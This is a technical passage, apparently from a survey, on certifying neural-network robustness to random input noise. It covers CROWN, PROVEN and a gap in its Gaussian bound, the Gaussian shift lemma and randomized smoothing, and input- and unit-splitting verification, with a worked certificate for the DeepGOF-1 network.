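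| δ | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.03L | 3.69L | 4.80L |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.29L | 4.78L | 5.68L |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.26L | 5.66L | 6.44L |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.44L | 6.77L | 7.43L |

Going from two classes to a thousand widens the band by 22% at δ = 10⁻⁶. For the ten digits, each mean margin must be at least 5.66 × 0.81 = 4.58.

Giving each rival an equal share of δ is simple but stricter than necessary, because most rivals are usually far behind and need much less than an equal share. We can instead calculate exp(−(mean margin)²/(2L²)) for each rival and check that the sum is at most δ. Suppose the closest rival has a mean margin of 4.4 and the other eight have at least 6. The closest rival fails the equal-shares test, but the sum is 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the certificate is valid.

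If we are sampling anyway, we can avoid the union bound by bounding the smallest of the nine margins directly. The smallest margin is a function of the input, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest of the nine margins' Lipschitz constants. One tail bound on this function covers all the rival classes, so its mean has to reach only 4.30, as with two classes. When several rivals are about equally close, this mean can be well below the smallest of the nine means, and the union bound may work better.

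### Enclosing the network between two linear functions

These guarantees all depend on the Lipschitz constant L, which must be at least as large as the network's steepest slope over all inputs. A linear relaxation only needs to hold near the input of interest, and it gives both a centre and a slope, so there is no need to estimate the mean separately.

The best-known method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) originally developed for worst-case verification in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Given a clean input x₀ and a box around it in which each coordinate may move by up to ε, CROWN finds two linear functions, one below the margin and one above it at every point of the box.

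It begins with a range [l, u] for each pre-activation, valid for every input in the box. Two lines bound the activation function over that range, one from above and one from below. If a ReLU unit's range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit is linear there and the two lines coincide. If the range includes zero, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues take α = 1 when u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the function. Tanh is convex below zero and concave above it, so a tangent lies above the curve and the chord lies below it when the range is entirely above zero. When the range is entirely below zero, the chord lies above the curve and a tangent lies below it.

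CROWN then works backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features. To get a lower bound, we replace each feature with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and therefore of the previous layer's features, so we can repeat the step until only the input remains:

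margin(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in the box.

The smallest value of the right side over the box is A·x₀ + c − ε Σ|Aᵢ|. If this is positive, no input in the box switches the decision to this rival. The same procedure gives the ranges for the deeper layers, with each pre-activation in place of the margin. The computation grows like m²n³ for m layers of n units. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 units.

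Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, two layers of two ReLU units, and no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
- k₁ = max(0, 4h₁ − 2h₂) and k₂ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂)
- f = −2k₁ + k₂.

The clean input is (0, 1) and ε is 2. Passing intervals through the layers gives a range of −36 to 28 for the pre-activation of k₁. Its weight in f is negative, so we use the upper line, 0.4375z + 15.75. The pre-activation of k₂ is never negative, so k₂ needs no relaxation. Substituting gives f ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5. Using the upper line for h₁ and a flat lower line (α = 0) for h₂ then gives

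f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The minimum of this function over the box is −42. The true minimum of f is −33, and interval arithmetic alone gives −56.

Because h₂ ranges from −10 to 18, the least-area rule would set its α to 1. That raises the linear function at the clean input from −36.75 to −25.75, but also makes it steeper, so its minimum over the box falls to −66. Both choices of α give valid lower bounds, so we can use whichever suits the purpose.

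### PROVEN

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PROVEN*, apply the same linear functions to random inputs. Their theorem states that for a random input X and any threshold a,

P(A·X + c > a) ≤ P(margin(X) > a) ≤ P(A′·X + c′ > a),

where A′·x + c′ is the upper linear function. The proof takes one step, since whenever the lower function is above a, so is the margin. That step requires the lower function to be below the margin at X, and CROWN proves this only for points in the box. The theorem therefore holds as written if X always stays in the box.

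For noise that does stay in the box, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. Let the coordinates of X be independent and symmetric about those of x₀, with each within ε of its centre, and write m = A·x₀ + c for the value of the lower function at the clean input. If m is at least a, then

P(margin(X) > a) ≥ 1 − exp(−(m − a)²/(2ε²|A|²)).

This is the earlier bound for independent features, with the input coordinates in place of the features. For a = 0 and a risk of 0.01%, it requires m ≥ 4.29ε|A|, while the worst-case test requires m > ε Σ|Aᵢ|. With 784 slopes of equal size, Σ|Aᵢ| is 28|A|, so the worst-case test requires an m about 6.5 times as large. The theorem covers one rival class at a time, so for ten classes we add nine such risks.

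The gains in certified radius were much smaller than 6.5-fold. The table gives the largest ε that Weng and colleagues could certify, averaged over ten images, with pixel values scaled to a range of length 1.

| Network (layers × units) | Worst case | 0.01% risk | Increase | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 79% | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76% | 0.05818 |
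| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 47% | 0.03601 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 34% | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 16% | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 11% | 0.00210 |

Accepting a risk of one in 10,000 enlarged the radius by 78.9% on the smallest network but by 10.6% on the seven-layer one. On some small convolutional networks the radius grew more, reaching up to 3.5 times the worst-case radius, while on a seven-layer convolutional network for TinyImageNet it grew by less than 2%.

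The last column helps explain the pattern. For the seven-layer network, even accepting a 95% risk of failure would raise the radius only from 0.00209 to 0.00210. At that point m is almost zero, and in a slightly larger box the lower function is negative at the clean image, so no tail bound could help. A larger box widens every unit's range, which loosens the lines, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. The relaxation therefore limits the certificate in deep networks far more than Hoeffding's inequality does.

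Later experiments support this. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, used sampling to certify MNIST networks for uniform noise at 99.999% confidence. On ReLU networks, their radii were 7 to 44 times PROVEN's. Most of the gap disappeared on linear classifiers, for which the relaxation is exact. Marzari and colleagues kept the lines but estimated the units' ranges from samples, and reported a radius 3.3 times PROVEN's published figure for the five-layer CIFAR network. Their guarantee is statistical because the sampled ranges might be too narrow.

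### The gap for Gaussian noise

For a Gaussian input, PROVEN doesn't need a concentration inequality. If X has mean x₀ and covariance matrix Σ, then A·X + c is exactly normal with mean m and variance s² = AΣAᵀ, so

P(A·X + c > a) = Φ((m − a)/s).

Weng and colleagues' corollary uses the probability that the linear function exceeds a as a lower bound on P(margin(X) > a). This bound would be proven if the linear function were below the margin everywhere. But a Gaussian input can fall outside any box, and outside the box the linear function may exceed the margin.

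In the two-input example with standard deviation 2/3 in each coordinate, the box extends three standard deviations each way. The linear function with the flat line for h₂ has mean −36.75 and standard deviation 1.30, so it falls to −40 or below with probability 0.0064. The input leaves the box with probability 0.0054. Therefore f falls to −40 or below with probability at most 0.0118, the sum of the two, which is nearly twice the corollary's figure.

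With more inputs, the omitted term dominates. According to a remark after the corollary, all inputs have to lie in the box, and the variance is limited, using the three-sigma rule, so that 99.7% of the density lies there. But 99.7% is the probability that a single normal variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean. For 784 independent normal variables, the probability that all of them do is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, it is 0.025%, or about one draw in 4,000.

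So for an MNIST image with noise set by this rule, a reported confidence of 99.99% proves only that the decision is right for about 12% of draws. The true figure can actually be that low. Let the clean input be 0, and let the margin be

1 − C Σᵢ [max(0, xᵢ − ε) + max(0, −xᵢ − ε)], with i running from 1 to 784.

This is a ReLU network with 1,568 hidden units. Inside the box every unit is off, so the margin is 1, CROWN's lower function is the constant 1, and the corollary gives a probability of 100% that the margin is positive. But 88% of draws fall outside the box, where the margin is negative for almost every input if C is large.

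Trained networks are unlikely to behave this way. On average only about two of the 784 pixels are outside their limits, usually by a little, so the formula may still give a good estimate, though not a proof.

The problem appears in both the 2018 preprint of *PROVEN* and the version published in 2019 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Both contain the remark about three standard deviations and write the corollary with "≈" instead of an inequality. The published paper added Gaussian results for convolutional networks, with radii up to 5.4 times the worst-case radius after ordinary training and 7 times after adversarial training. In the slides for the conference talk, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, from the same team, call the 99.99% confidence level provable, although the formula still has the "≈".

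The published description of these experiments also leaves the noise level unclear. It caps the standard deviation at a third of the worst-case radius, which is smaller than the radius PROVEN certifies. If the noise stayed at that cap while the box grew, the box would contain more of the draws. For a two-layer convolutional ReLU network whose radius grew from 0.04565 to 0.06975, the box would extend 4.6 standard deviations and miss 0.36% of draws, still 36 times the permitted 0.01%. For the network with the 5.4-fold increase, it would extend 16 standard deviations and miss practically none. The certificate would then be sound, but the 5.4-fold increase would be in the size of the box, not in the amount of noise the network can tolerate.

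### What a sound version must add

The repair is to count the draws that leave the box as failures:

P(margin(X) ≤ a) ≤ P(A·X + c ≤ a) + P(X is outside the box).

Wang and Tsiotras call PROVEN sound, which is correct for bounded noise. For unbounded inputs, Wang and Tsiotras's method starts from a region that contains the input with probability at least 1 − δ. The total risk must therefore include the probability, at most δ, that the input falls outside that region.

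To keep the extra term small, the box must be wide compared with the noise. Suppose the total risk is 10⁻⁴ and we allow half of it for leaving the box. With 784 independent pixels, the box must extend 5.41 standard deviations each way, so for a given box, the noise level we can certify is 45% lower than under the three-sigma rule. For a total risk of 10⁻⁶, the box must extend 6.18 standard deviations. As with the Lipschitz bound, a stricter δ requires only a slightly wider box, but widening the box also loosens the lines, and PROVEN's results suggest that deep networks can tolerate little extra looseness. Methods that divide the input space avoid some of the looseness by using separate lines for each part. The next section shows how to avoid the box by giving every unit its own probabilistic range.

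A simpler sound method uses a region of likely inputs instead of the tail of the linear function. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) takes an ellipsoid that contains the Gaussian input with probability p and checks that every point in it gives a safe output, which proves that the output is safe with probability at least p. The check must cover the worst point of the ellipsoid, even though a random input is unlikely to be anywhere near it. With 784 independent coordinates and a risk of 10⁻⁶, the ellipsoid is a sphere with a radius of about 31 standard deviations, so a linear function with slope A can fall by 31|A| standard deviations inside it. If we instead use the normal tail of the linear function and reserve half the risk for inputs outside the box, we need to allow for a fall of only 4.89|A| standard deviations.

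Truncating the noise, which means redrawing it whenever it leaves the box, adds no extra term to the bound. Independent coordinates stay independent, and truncating a normal variable symmetrically never increases its moment generating function. Chernoff's method then gives a probability of at most exp(−(m − a)²/(2s²)) that the margin is at or below a, provided that m ≥ a. Real sensors don't redraw their noise, though, and with 784 pixels and a box that extends three standard deviations each way, redrawing would discard 88% of the draws.

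## A certificate worked through for one trained network

DeepGOF-1, the neural network described in the first section, tests whether a logistic risk model fits its data. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) certifies it in two ways. Each certificate gives a signal strength at which the network provably detects a signal in a Gaussian input 95% of the time. The first uses linear relaxation and requires 19 to 52 times as many patients as simulation shows to be enough. The second uses a fact about shifted normal distributions and requires 2 to 3% more patients than simulation shows to be enough.

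### The network and the claim to prove

DeepGOF-1 sorts patients into a 6 × 6 grid by the ranks of two of their measurements, such as blood pressure and breathing rate. In each cell it adds up the differences between the outcomes (1 for a death, 0 for survival) and the predicted risks, then divides by the standard deviation that the risk model implies for that sum. If the risk model is correct, each of the 36 numbers is approximately standard normal. Errors in the model produce patterns across the grid, such as a stripe when it leaves out a squared term or a saddle when it leaves out an interaction between the two measurements.

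A small convolutional network turns this map into one score. It has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 32 filters of size 3 × 3, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, a readout that takes the maximum and the mean of each of the 32 final channels, a layer of 64 ReLU units and a linear output. The network has 160 + 4,640 + 9,248 + 4,160 + 65 = 18,273 weights and biases, all fixed after training. It contains 2,080 ReLU units. Each comparison inside a maximum can be relaxed in the same way as a ReLU, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The 1,120 comparisons bring the total to 3,200 units in ten layers.

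For the certificates, a Gaussian vector replaces the map:

m = tv + e.

Here v is a vector of length 1 that gives the shape of the pattern, t is its strength, and e is a standard Gaussian vector with 36 coordinates. We want the smallest t for which we can prove that the score exceeds 2.4865 with probability at least 0.95. On pure noise, the score exceeds this threshold at most 5% of the time. To express t as a number of patients n, Ebrahim and colleagues assume that t = √n/2, so n = 4t².

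### A band for every unit

CROWN, the relaxation method from the previous section, requires a range for every pre-activation and usually computes it from a box around the input. A box that contains all 36 coordinates of e with probability 0.975 extends 3.39 standard deviations each way. For a unit that depends equally on all 36 coordinates, this box allows a deviation of 3.39 × 6 = 20.3 of the unit's own standard deviations, which practically never happens, so it is better to compute the range from the unit's own distribution.

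In the first layer, the pre-activation w·(tv + e) + b is exactly normal with mean t(w·v) + b and standard deviation |w|. Its range is the mean plus or minus 4.47|w|. As in CROWN, two lines enclose the ReLU over this range. Substituting these lines gives a lower and an upper linear function of e for every pre-activation in the second layer. A linear function λ·e + c is also normal, with mean c and standard deviation |λ|, so the next range runs from c − 4.47|λ| for the lower function to c + 4.47|λ| for the upper one. Repeating this through the network gives a linear lower bound on the score. The method handles dependence between features because every bound is a function of the same e, and coefficients that cancel do so before we compute |λ|.

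The figure of 4.47 comes from the union bound. Each of the 3,200 ranges can fail on two sides, so 6,400 events share half of the allowed 0.05, and each gets 0.025/6,400 = 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. A normal variable falls more than 4.47 standard deviations below its mean with this probability. A single range would need 2.24 standard deviations for the same 0.025, so covering 3,200 units only doubles the width.

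The other 0.025 is for the chance that the final lower bound on the score, λ·e + c, is at or below the threshold. That probability is Φ((2.4865 − c)/|λ|), which is at most 0.025 if c is at least 2.4865 + 1.96|λ|. The total failure probability is then at most 0.05.

This argument isn't circular, even though the lines in one layer are valid only if the units in earlier layers stay within their ranges. The coefficients λ and c depend only on the network, v, t and the chosen band width, so λ·e + c is normal over all draws of e, including those where it isn't a valid bound. When all 6,400 inequalities hold, the first layer's ranges are correct, so its lines are valid, so the second layer's ranges are correct, and so on up to the score. We count every other draw as a failure. PROVEN's formula for Gaussian inputs left out a term for failures of this kind.

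### Charging only for the relaxations used

The basic version pays for both sides of every range, but the proof doesn't need them all. What it needs depends on how the relaxation treats the unit:

- If the range lies above zero, the relaxation replaces max(0, z) with z, which requires only that z is not negative. A unit whose mean is eight standard deviations above zero violates this with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so it costs almost nothing.
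- If the range lies below zero, the relaxation replaces the unit with 0, which requires only that z is not positive.
- If the range includes zero and the unit has a negative coefficient, the proof uses the upper line. This line is valid only between the two ends of the range, so both sides count.
- If the range includes zero and the coefficient is positive or zero, the proof uses the lower line, either 0 or z. Both are below max(0, z) for every z, so there is nothing to pay.

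If a unit appears in several bounds, its failure probability is counted only once, at the level set by the strictest of them. The count must also include every earlier unit whose lines helped produce that unit's range. Avoiding repeated counting leaves more probability for each band, so the bands can be narrower.

| Shape of the pattern | True t | Certified t, basic | Certified t, refined | True n | Certified n, refined | Ratio |
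|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4.27 | 32.07 | 30.78 | 73 | 3,790 | 52 |
| Diffuse | 5.10 | 34.37 | 32.83 | 104 | 4,311 | 41 |
| Stripe | 5.55 | 40.06 | 38.34 | 123 | 5,881 | 48 |
| Saddle | 7.16 | 47.33 | 44.84 | 205 | 8,044 | 39 |
| Random | 13.53 | 62.47 | 58.99 | 732 | 13,919 | 19 |

The "true" values are those at which the score exceeded the threshold in 95% of simulated draws from the same Gaussian model. The refinement lowers the certified t by only 4 to 6%. The certified signal is still 4.4 to 7.2 times as strong as necessary, and squaring these factors gives the ratios in the last column.

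### Where the looseness comes from

Ebrahim and colleagues checked the refined certificate on 200,000 draws for each shape. At least one of its relaxations was invalid in about 0.5% of draws, while the certificate had allowed for 4.5 to 4.8%. The linear lower bound never exceeded the actual score, and the score was above the threshold in practically every draw.

The union bound therefore overstates the risk by a factor of eight to ten, but this explains little of the gap. Giving each of the 6,400 events ten times its share of the probability would shrink the bands only from 4.47 to 3.95 standard deviations.

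The lines themselves loosen the bound far more. For example, a pre-activation z with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 is negative in about one draw in 740, so the feature ReLU(z) almost always equals z, and its mean is 3.00. But the range of z, from −1.47 to 7.47, includes zero, so the upper line is 0.836z + 1.23, whose mean is 3.74. Whenever the proof uses this line, it overestimates the feature by 0.74 on average to cover the rare negative draws.

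As in PROVEN, these errors build up from layer to layer. Each filter in the third layer combines 288 features, and in a lower bound every error in those features lowers the result, so the errors can't cancel. A stronger signal helps because it moves the means of many pre-activations away from zero while the noise stays the same, so more units are clearly on or off. But at the signal strengths of interest, more than 2,000 of the 3,200 units could still be either.

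Ebrahim and colleagues also tried tighter relaxations, ideal ranges for the intermediate units, and Lipschitz constants. All of these needed at least about ten times the true sample size. The smallest Lipschitz constant they could prove for the whole network was 1,736, although the steepest slope they found by sampling and by a targeted search was 3.82. For δ = 0.05, the Gaussian concentration inequality with L = 1,736 requires the mean score to exceed the threshold by about 4,250. With L = 3.82, the required margin would be 9.4, but the search does not prove that 3.82 is an upper bound on the slope.

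### The Gaussian shift lemma

The second certificate doesn't bound the score at all. It follows the probability of detection directly as the signal changes. Let A be any set of maps, and let H(μ) be the probability that μ + e is in A. The Gaussian shift lemma states that if the mean moves from μ to μ′, a distance of s, then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(μ)) − s) ≤ H(μ′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(μ)) + s).

Moving the mean by s changes Φ⁻¹ of an event's probability by at most s. For example, if the probability is 0.95, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645. Moving the mean by 0.1 then keeps the probability between Φ(1.545) and Φ(1.745), or 0.939 and 0.960.

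To prove the upper bound, let p = H(μ) and suppose that p is strictly between 0 and 1. (If it is 0 or 1, it stays the same after any shift.) Let u be the unit vector pointing from μ to μ′. The shift multiplies the probability density at a point x by

exp(s·u·(x − μ) − s²/2),

which increases with u·(x − μ). Now compare A with the half-space B of all points where u·(x − μ) ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Before the shift, B also has probability p, so the part of B outside A has the same probability as the part of A outside B. The shift multiplies the density by at least some number k everywhere in B and by less than k everywhere outside it. After the shift, B is therefore at least as probable as A. But u·(x − μ) is then normal with mean s and variance 1, so the probability of B is exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s). This proves the upper bound, and applying it to the complement of A gives the lower bound.

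The lemma is exact for half-spaces whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift, so no better bound can hold for all sets. The proof makes no assumption about A, so if A is the set of maps that a network scores above 2.4865, the lemma holds whatever the network's number of layers, weights or Lipschitz constant.

Bobkov (1999), in *The Size of Singular Component and Shift Inequalities*, already calls this the Gaussian shift inequality and notes that half-spaces attain equality. He also determines which other distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates satisfy it when s is multiplied by some constant, and the two-sided exponential distribution is one of them.

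### Randomized smoothing

In machine learning, the lemma became known through randomized smoothing, a defence against small changes that an adversary makes to an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier returns the class that the original chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Suppose there are two classes and the original chooses the first with probability p > 1/2 under this noise. If the adversary moves the input by a distance s, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), so the new classifier's decision can't change if s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.16.

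Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method with a guarantee based on differential privacy, and Li and colleagues then improved the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger radius than either, the largest that p alone can justify. Their argument and the proof above are both similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was provably correct on 49% of images for every change of length below 0.5. No other certified defence at the time could handle networks large enough for this task.

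The general form, in which Φ⁻¹ of a noise-averaged function has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, appeared soon afterwards in two independent papers. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derives it from one of Cohen and colleagues' lemmas. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses gradients instead. Among all events of probability p, a half-space's probability changes fastest as the mean moves, and for σ = 1 its rate of change is the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). Dividing this rate by the slope of Φ at that point gives exactly 1. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the lemma to a network's internal features instead of its decisions.

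In the DeepGOF-1 certificate, the noise is part of the data and the shift is a change in signal strength, whereas in randomized smoothing the user adds the noise and an adversary causes the shift.

### From sampled strengths to every strength

For one value of t, simulation is enough. We draw many noisy maps, count how often the score exceeds the threshold, and use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) lower confidence limit on the detection probability. The lemma extends such results to all the values in between. If the limit at strength tⱼ is qⱼ, then at any other strength t the probability of detection is at least

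Φ(Φ⁻¹(qⱼ) − |t − tⱼ|),

and we can use whichever tⱼ gives the largest value.

Near the true value, Ebrahim and colleagues placed the sampled strengths 0.1 apart, with 100,000 draws at each. Every t in this region is within 0.05 of a sampled strength, so a limit of 0.955 at the sampled strengths guarantees 0.95 between them. The confidence limits require a further margin because all of them must hold at once with probability 0.999. The step pattern has about 260 sampled strengths, so each limit has to be about 4.5 standard errors, or 0.3 percentage points, below the observed frequency.

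The certificate covers every sample size above the certified one, so it must also hold for arbitrarily strong signals. The sampled strengths stop at t = 250. Beyond that, Ebrahim and colleagues use the fact that |e| is at most 8.74 with probability 0.9999, and they count the remaining draws as failures. They use CROWN to show that every map within 8.74 of tv scores above the threshold, for t up to several thousand.

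The argument for still larger t uses a copy of the network that has no biases. The copy's score for the pure signal tv is exactly proportional to t, and the two networks' scores never differ by more than 100.7. For the step pattern the slope is 2.2, so the score is at least 2.2t − 100.7 − 1,736 × 8.74, which is high enough once t reaches 6,944. The Lipschitz constant of 1,736 is very loose, but the signal is strong enough here to compensate. The argument requires a positive slope. For a checkerboard pattern the slope is −0.28, so a stronger signal eventually lowers the score and no such certificate can exist.

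The method gives the following sample sizes. The deployed test compares the score with 199 simulated scores instead of a fixed threshold, and raises an alarm if at most nine of them equal or exceed it. The last two columns show results for this rule, still within the Gaussian model.

| Shape | 95% detection: true n | Certified n | 50% detection: true n | Certified n | 95%, rank rule: true n | Certified n |
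|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 73 | 75 | 21 | 22 | 74 | 79 |
| Diffuse | 104 | 107 | 37 | 39 | 106 | 112 |
| Stripe | 123 | 126 | 45 | 46 | 125 | 132 |
| Saddle | 205 | 209 | 88 | 92 | 209 | 221 |
| Random | 732 | 751 | 313 | 325 | 746 | 794 |

### What each certificate proves

The second certificate is far tighter but gives a weaker kind of guarantee, because its sample sizes depend on random draws that could have been misleading. For each shape, the fixed-threshold results hold with probability at least 0.998, and all twenty results (five shapes, two detection rates and two decision rules) hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.988. The first certificate's detection bound uses no samples, so at t = 30.78 the step pattern's score exceeds 2.4865 with probability at least 0.95, with no added chance of error from sampling. Both certificates rely on simulation for the claim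 that the score on noise alone exceeds 2.4865 at most 5% of the time.

The two certificates also differ in how they handle small failure probabilities. To allow one missed detection in a billion instead of one in twenty, the basic version of the first certificate would widen its bands from 4.47 to 7.38 standard deviations. This would require a stronger signal but hardly any more computation. The second would need about 12 billion draws at a single signal strength, with no failures, because the lemma extends a sampled result to nearby strengths only with some loss and can never raise the detection probability above what the samples support. For a detection probability of 95%, about six million runs of this small network are enough for the step pattern.

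Neither certificate is a guarantee about DeepGOF-1 as doctors or statisticians would use it, and Ebrahim and colleagues say so. The real map becomes Gaussian only as the number of patients grows. With 75 patients there are about two per cell, and the sum of two patients' residuals can take at most four values. The certificates also assume independent noise, but the cells are correlated because fitting the logistic model absorbs part of the residuals. A third difference is the fixed threshold. The rank rule in the table removes this difference, but the rule's simulated scores come from the Gaussian model rather than from refitted logistic models.

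The lemma applies to correlated noise if we measure the shift relative to the noise's covariance, but the published sample sizes are for independent noise. A separate formula for the test's power uses the correct covariance, and it agreed with simulations of the complete test at 32,000 patients. But the formula is a large-sample limit and gives no bound on the error at 75 patients.

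## Guarantees by dividing the input space or by sampling

A linear relaxation is loose because one pair of lines has to cover both the inputs that switch a unit on and those that switch it off. If we divide the inputs into regions where every unit stays either on or off, a ReLU network is linear in each region, and we don't need a relaxation. The other alternative to a tail bound is to run the network on random inputs. This works for any network, but misleading samples can lead to a false guarantee. As before, δ is the probability that a random input fails, and β is the probability of drawing misleading samples, so the confidence is 1 − β.

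### Adding up the linear pieces

Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the input space into convex polytopes, which deeper layers cut into smaller ones. Within each polytope the output is a linear function of the input, so the inputs there that give an output of at most y form another polytope. Integrating the input's density over each of these new polytopes and adding the results gives the exact probability that the output is at most y.

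Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, carry out this calculation. They cut the polytopes into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, because there is an exact formula for the integral of a polynomial over a simplex. A normal density isn't a polynomial, so they enclose it between two functions that are constant on each simplex. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the output's distribution function. For tanh networks, they first enclose each activation function between two piecewise linear ones to get one ReLU network above the original and one below it. Smaller pieces bring the bounds as close to the true distribution function as we like. The inputs must stay in a bounded box, so for a Gaussian input we have to count draws outside the box as failures.

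The experiments used small networks with one to three random inputs. For a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and noise in a single input, the upper and lower bounds on the distribution function were 0.013 apart on average. For networks trained on Iris and Wine, two small standard datasets, the average gap ranged from 0.0001 to 0.076. Sampling is usually more precise, since 100 million random samples estimate the distribution function with a standard error of at most 0.00005, but it doesn't give a proof. Where the distribution function is almost flat, the bounds are much tighter than average, and the sampling estimates often fell outside them.

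The method can't handle many random inputs because there are too many polytopes. For one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, the largest possible number is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. For 100 units this is 5,051 with two inputs, 79 million with five and about 2 × 10¹³ with ten. With 100 inputs or more it is 2¹⁰⁰. Width matters too, since with five inputs, going from 100 to 200 units multiplies the number by about 33. For deeper networks, Kofnov and colleagues cite a limit that grows like the width raised to the power of d times the number of layers.

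### Dividing the inputs into boxes

We can bound the probability of a safe output without finding every polytope. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* describes a method that divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to prove each one safe throughout or unsafe throughout, or else leaves it undecided. After a rotation that makes the Gaussian coordinates independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

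The search starts from a box that contains more than 99.999% of the input distribution and repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box. To decide where to cut, the algorithm runs the network on random points in the box and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts along one coordinate at a time so that the points in each part have similar outputs. The samples affect only where the cuts go, and CROWN proves every label, so the limits hold without any β.

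The main test used nine networks, each with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 units, from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The gaps between the lower and upper bounds were 0.015 to 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. For one network, the probability of a safe output is between 0.9847 and 1. ProbStar, an earlier method that follows the linear pieces through the network, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120. A simpler search that always halves the longest side of a box didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

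The results were much worse with nine inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with five hidden layers of 20 units, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 in four tests of 13 to 34 seconds each. A gap of 0.65 gives almost no information about how safe the controller is. These tests stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻³, whereas the limit for ACAS Xu was 10⁻⁵.

A rough calculation shows why extra inputs require so much more computation. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. This boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through roughly (1/h)^(d−1) boxes of width h, whose total volume is proportional to h. Halving the gap means halving h, which takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. That is 16 times as many for five inputs, 256 times for nine, and more than 10²³⁵ times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Cutting in the right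 places avoids wasting boxes on regions far from the boundary, but boxes still have to cover the boundary. Small failure probabilities also require many more boxes. By the same estimate, narrowing a gap of 0.015 to 10⁻⁶ with five inputs would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many, whereas a tail bound needs no extra computation for a smaller δ. Wider and deeper networks loosen CROWN's lines, so boxes must be smaller before CROWN can decide them.

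### Splitting on the units instead

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, divides the inputs according to the signs of pre-activations. It begins with a linear relaxation of the whole network. If this doesn't settle whether the output is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm picks a unit that could be on or off and makes a branch for each state. The unit is linear in each branch, so the new relaxations are tighter.

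BaB-prob computes a lower bound on the probability that an input belongs to a branch and has a positive margin. It replaces the margin and every pre-activation on which it has split with linear bounds, then finds the probability that all of these linear functions have the required signs. For a Gaussian input, the functions are a few correlated normal variables. Using the opposite linear bounds gives an upper bound on the probability. The algorithm adds up the probability bounds over all branches, splits the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds, and stops when the totals are tight enough to decide whether the guarantee holds. In the worst case it has to split on all m units, which can produce 2ᵐ branches. The relaxation is then exact, so the method is complete as well as sound.

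Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PROVEN and with an input-splitting method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter. For each task, a method had 120 seconds to decide whether a margin stays positive with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the share of tasks each method settled and the average time. For BaB-prob, it gives results for the better of two rules for choosing units.

| Network (hidden layers × units) | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
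|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% (80 s) | 100% (0.3 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 1,024 | 784 | 20% | 10% (108 s) | 93% (27 s) |
| MNIST, 10 × 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) |
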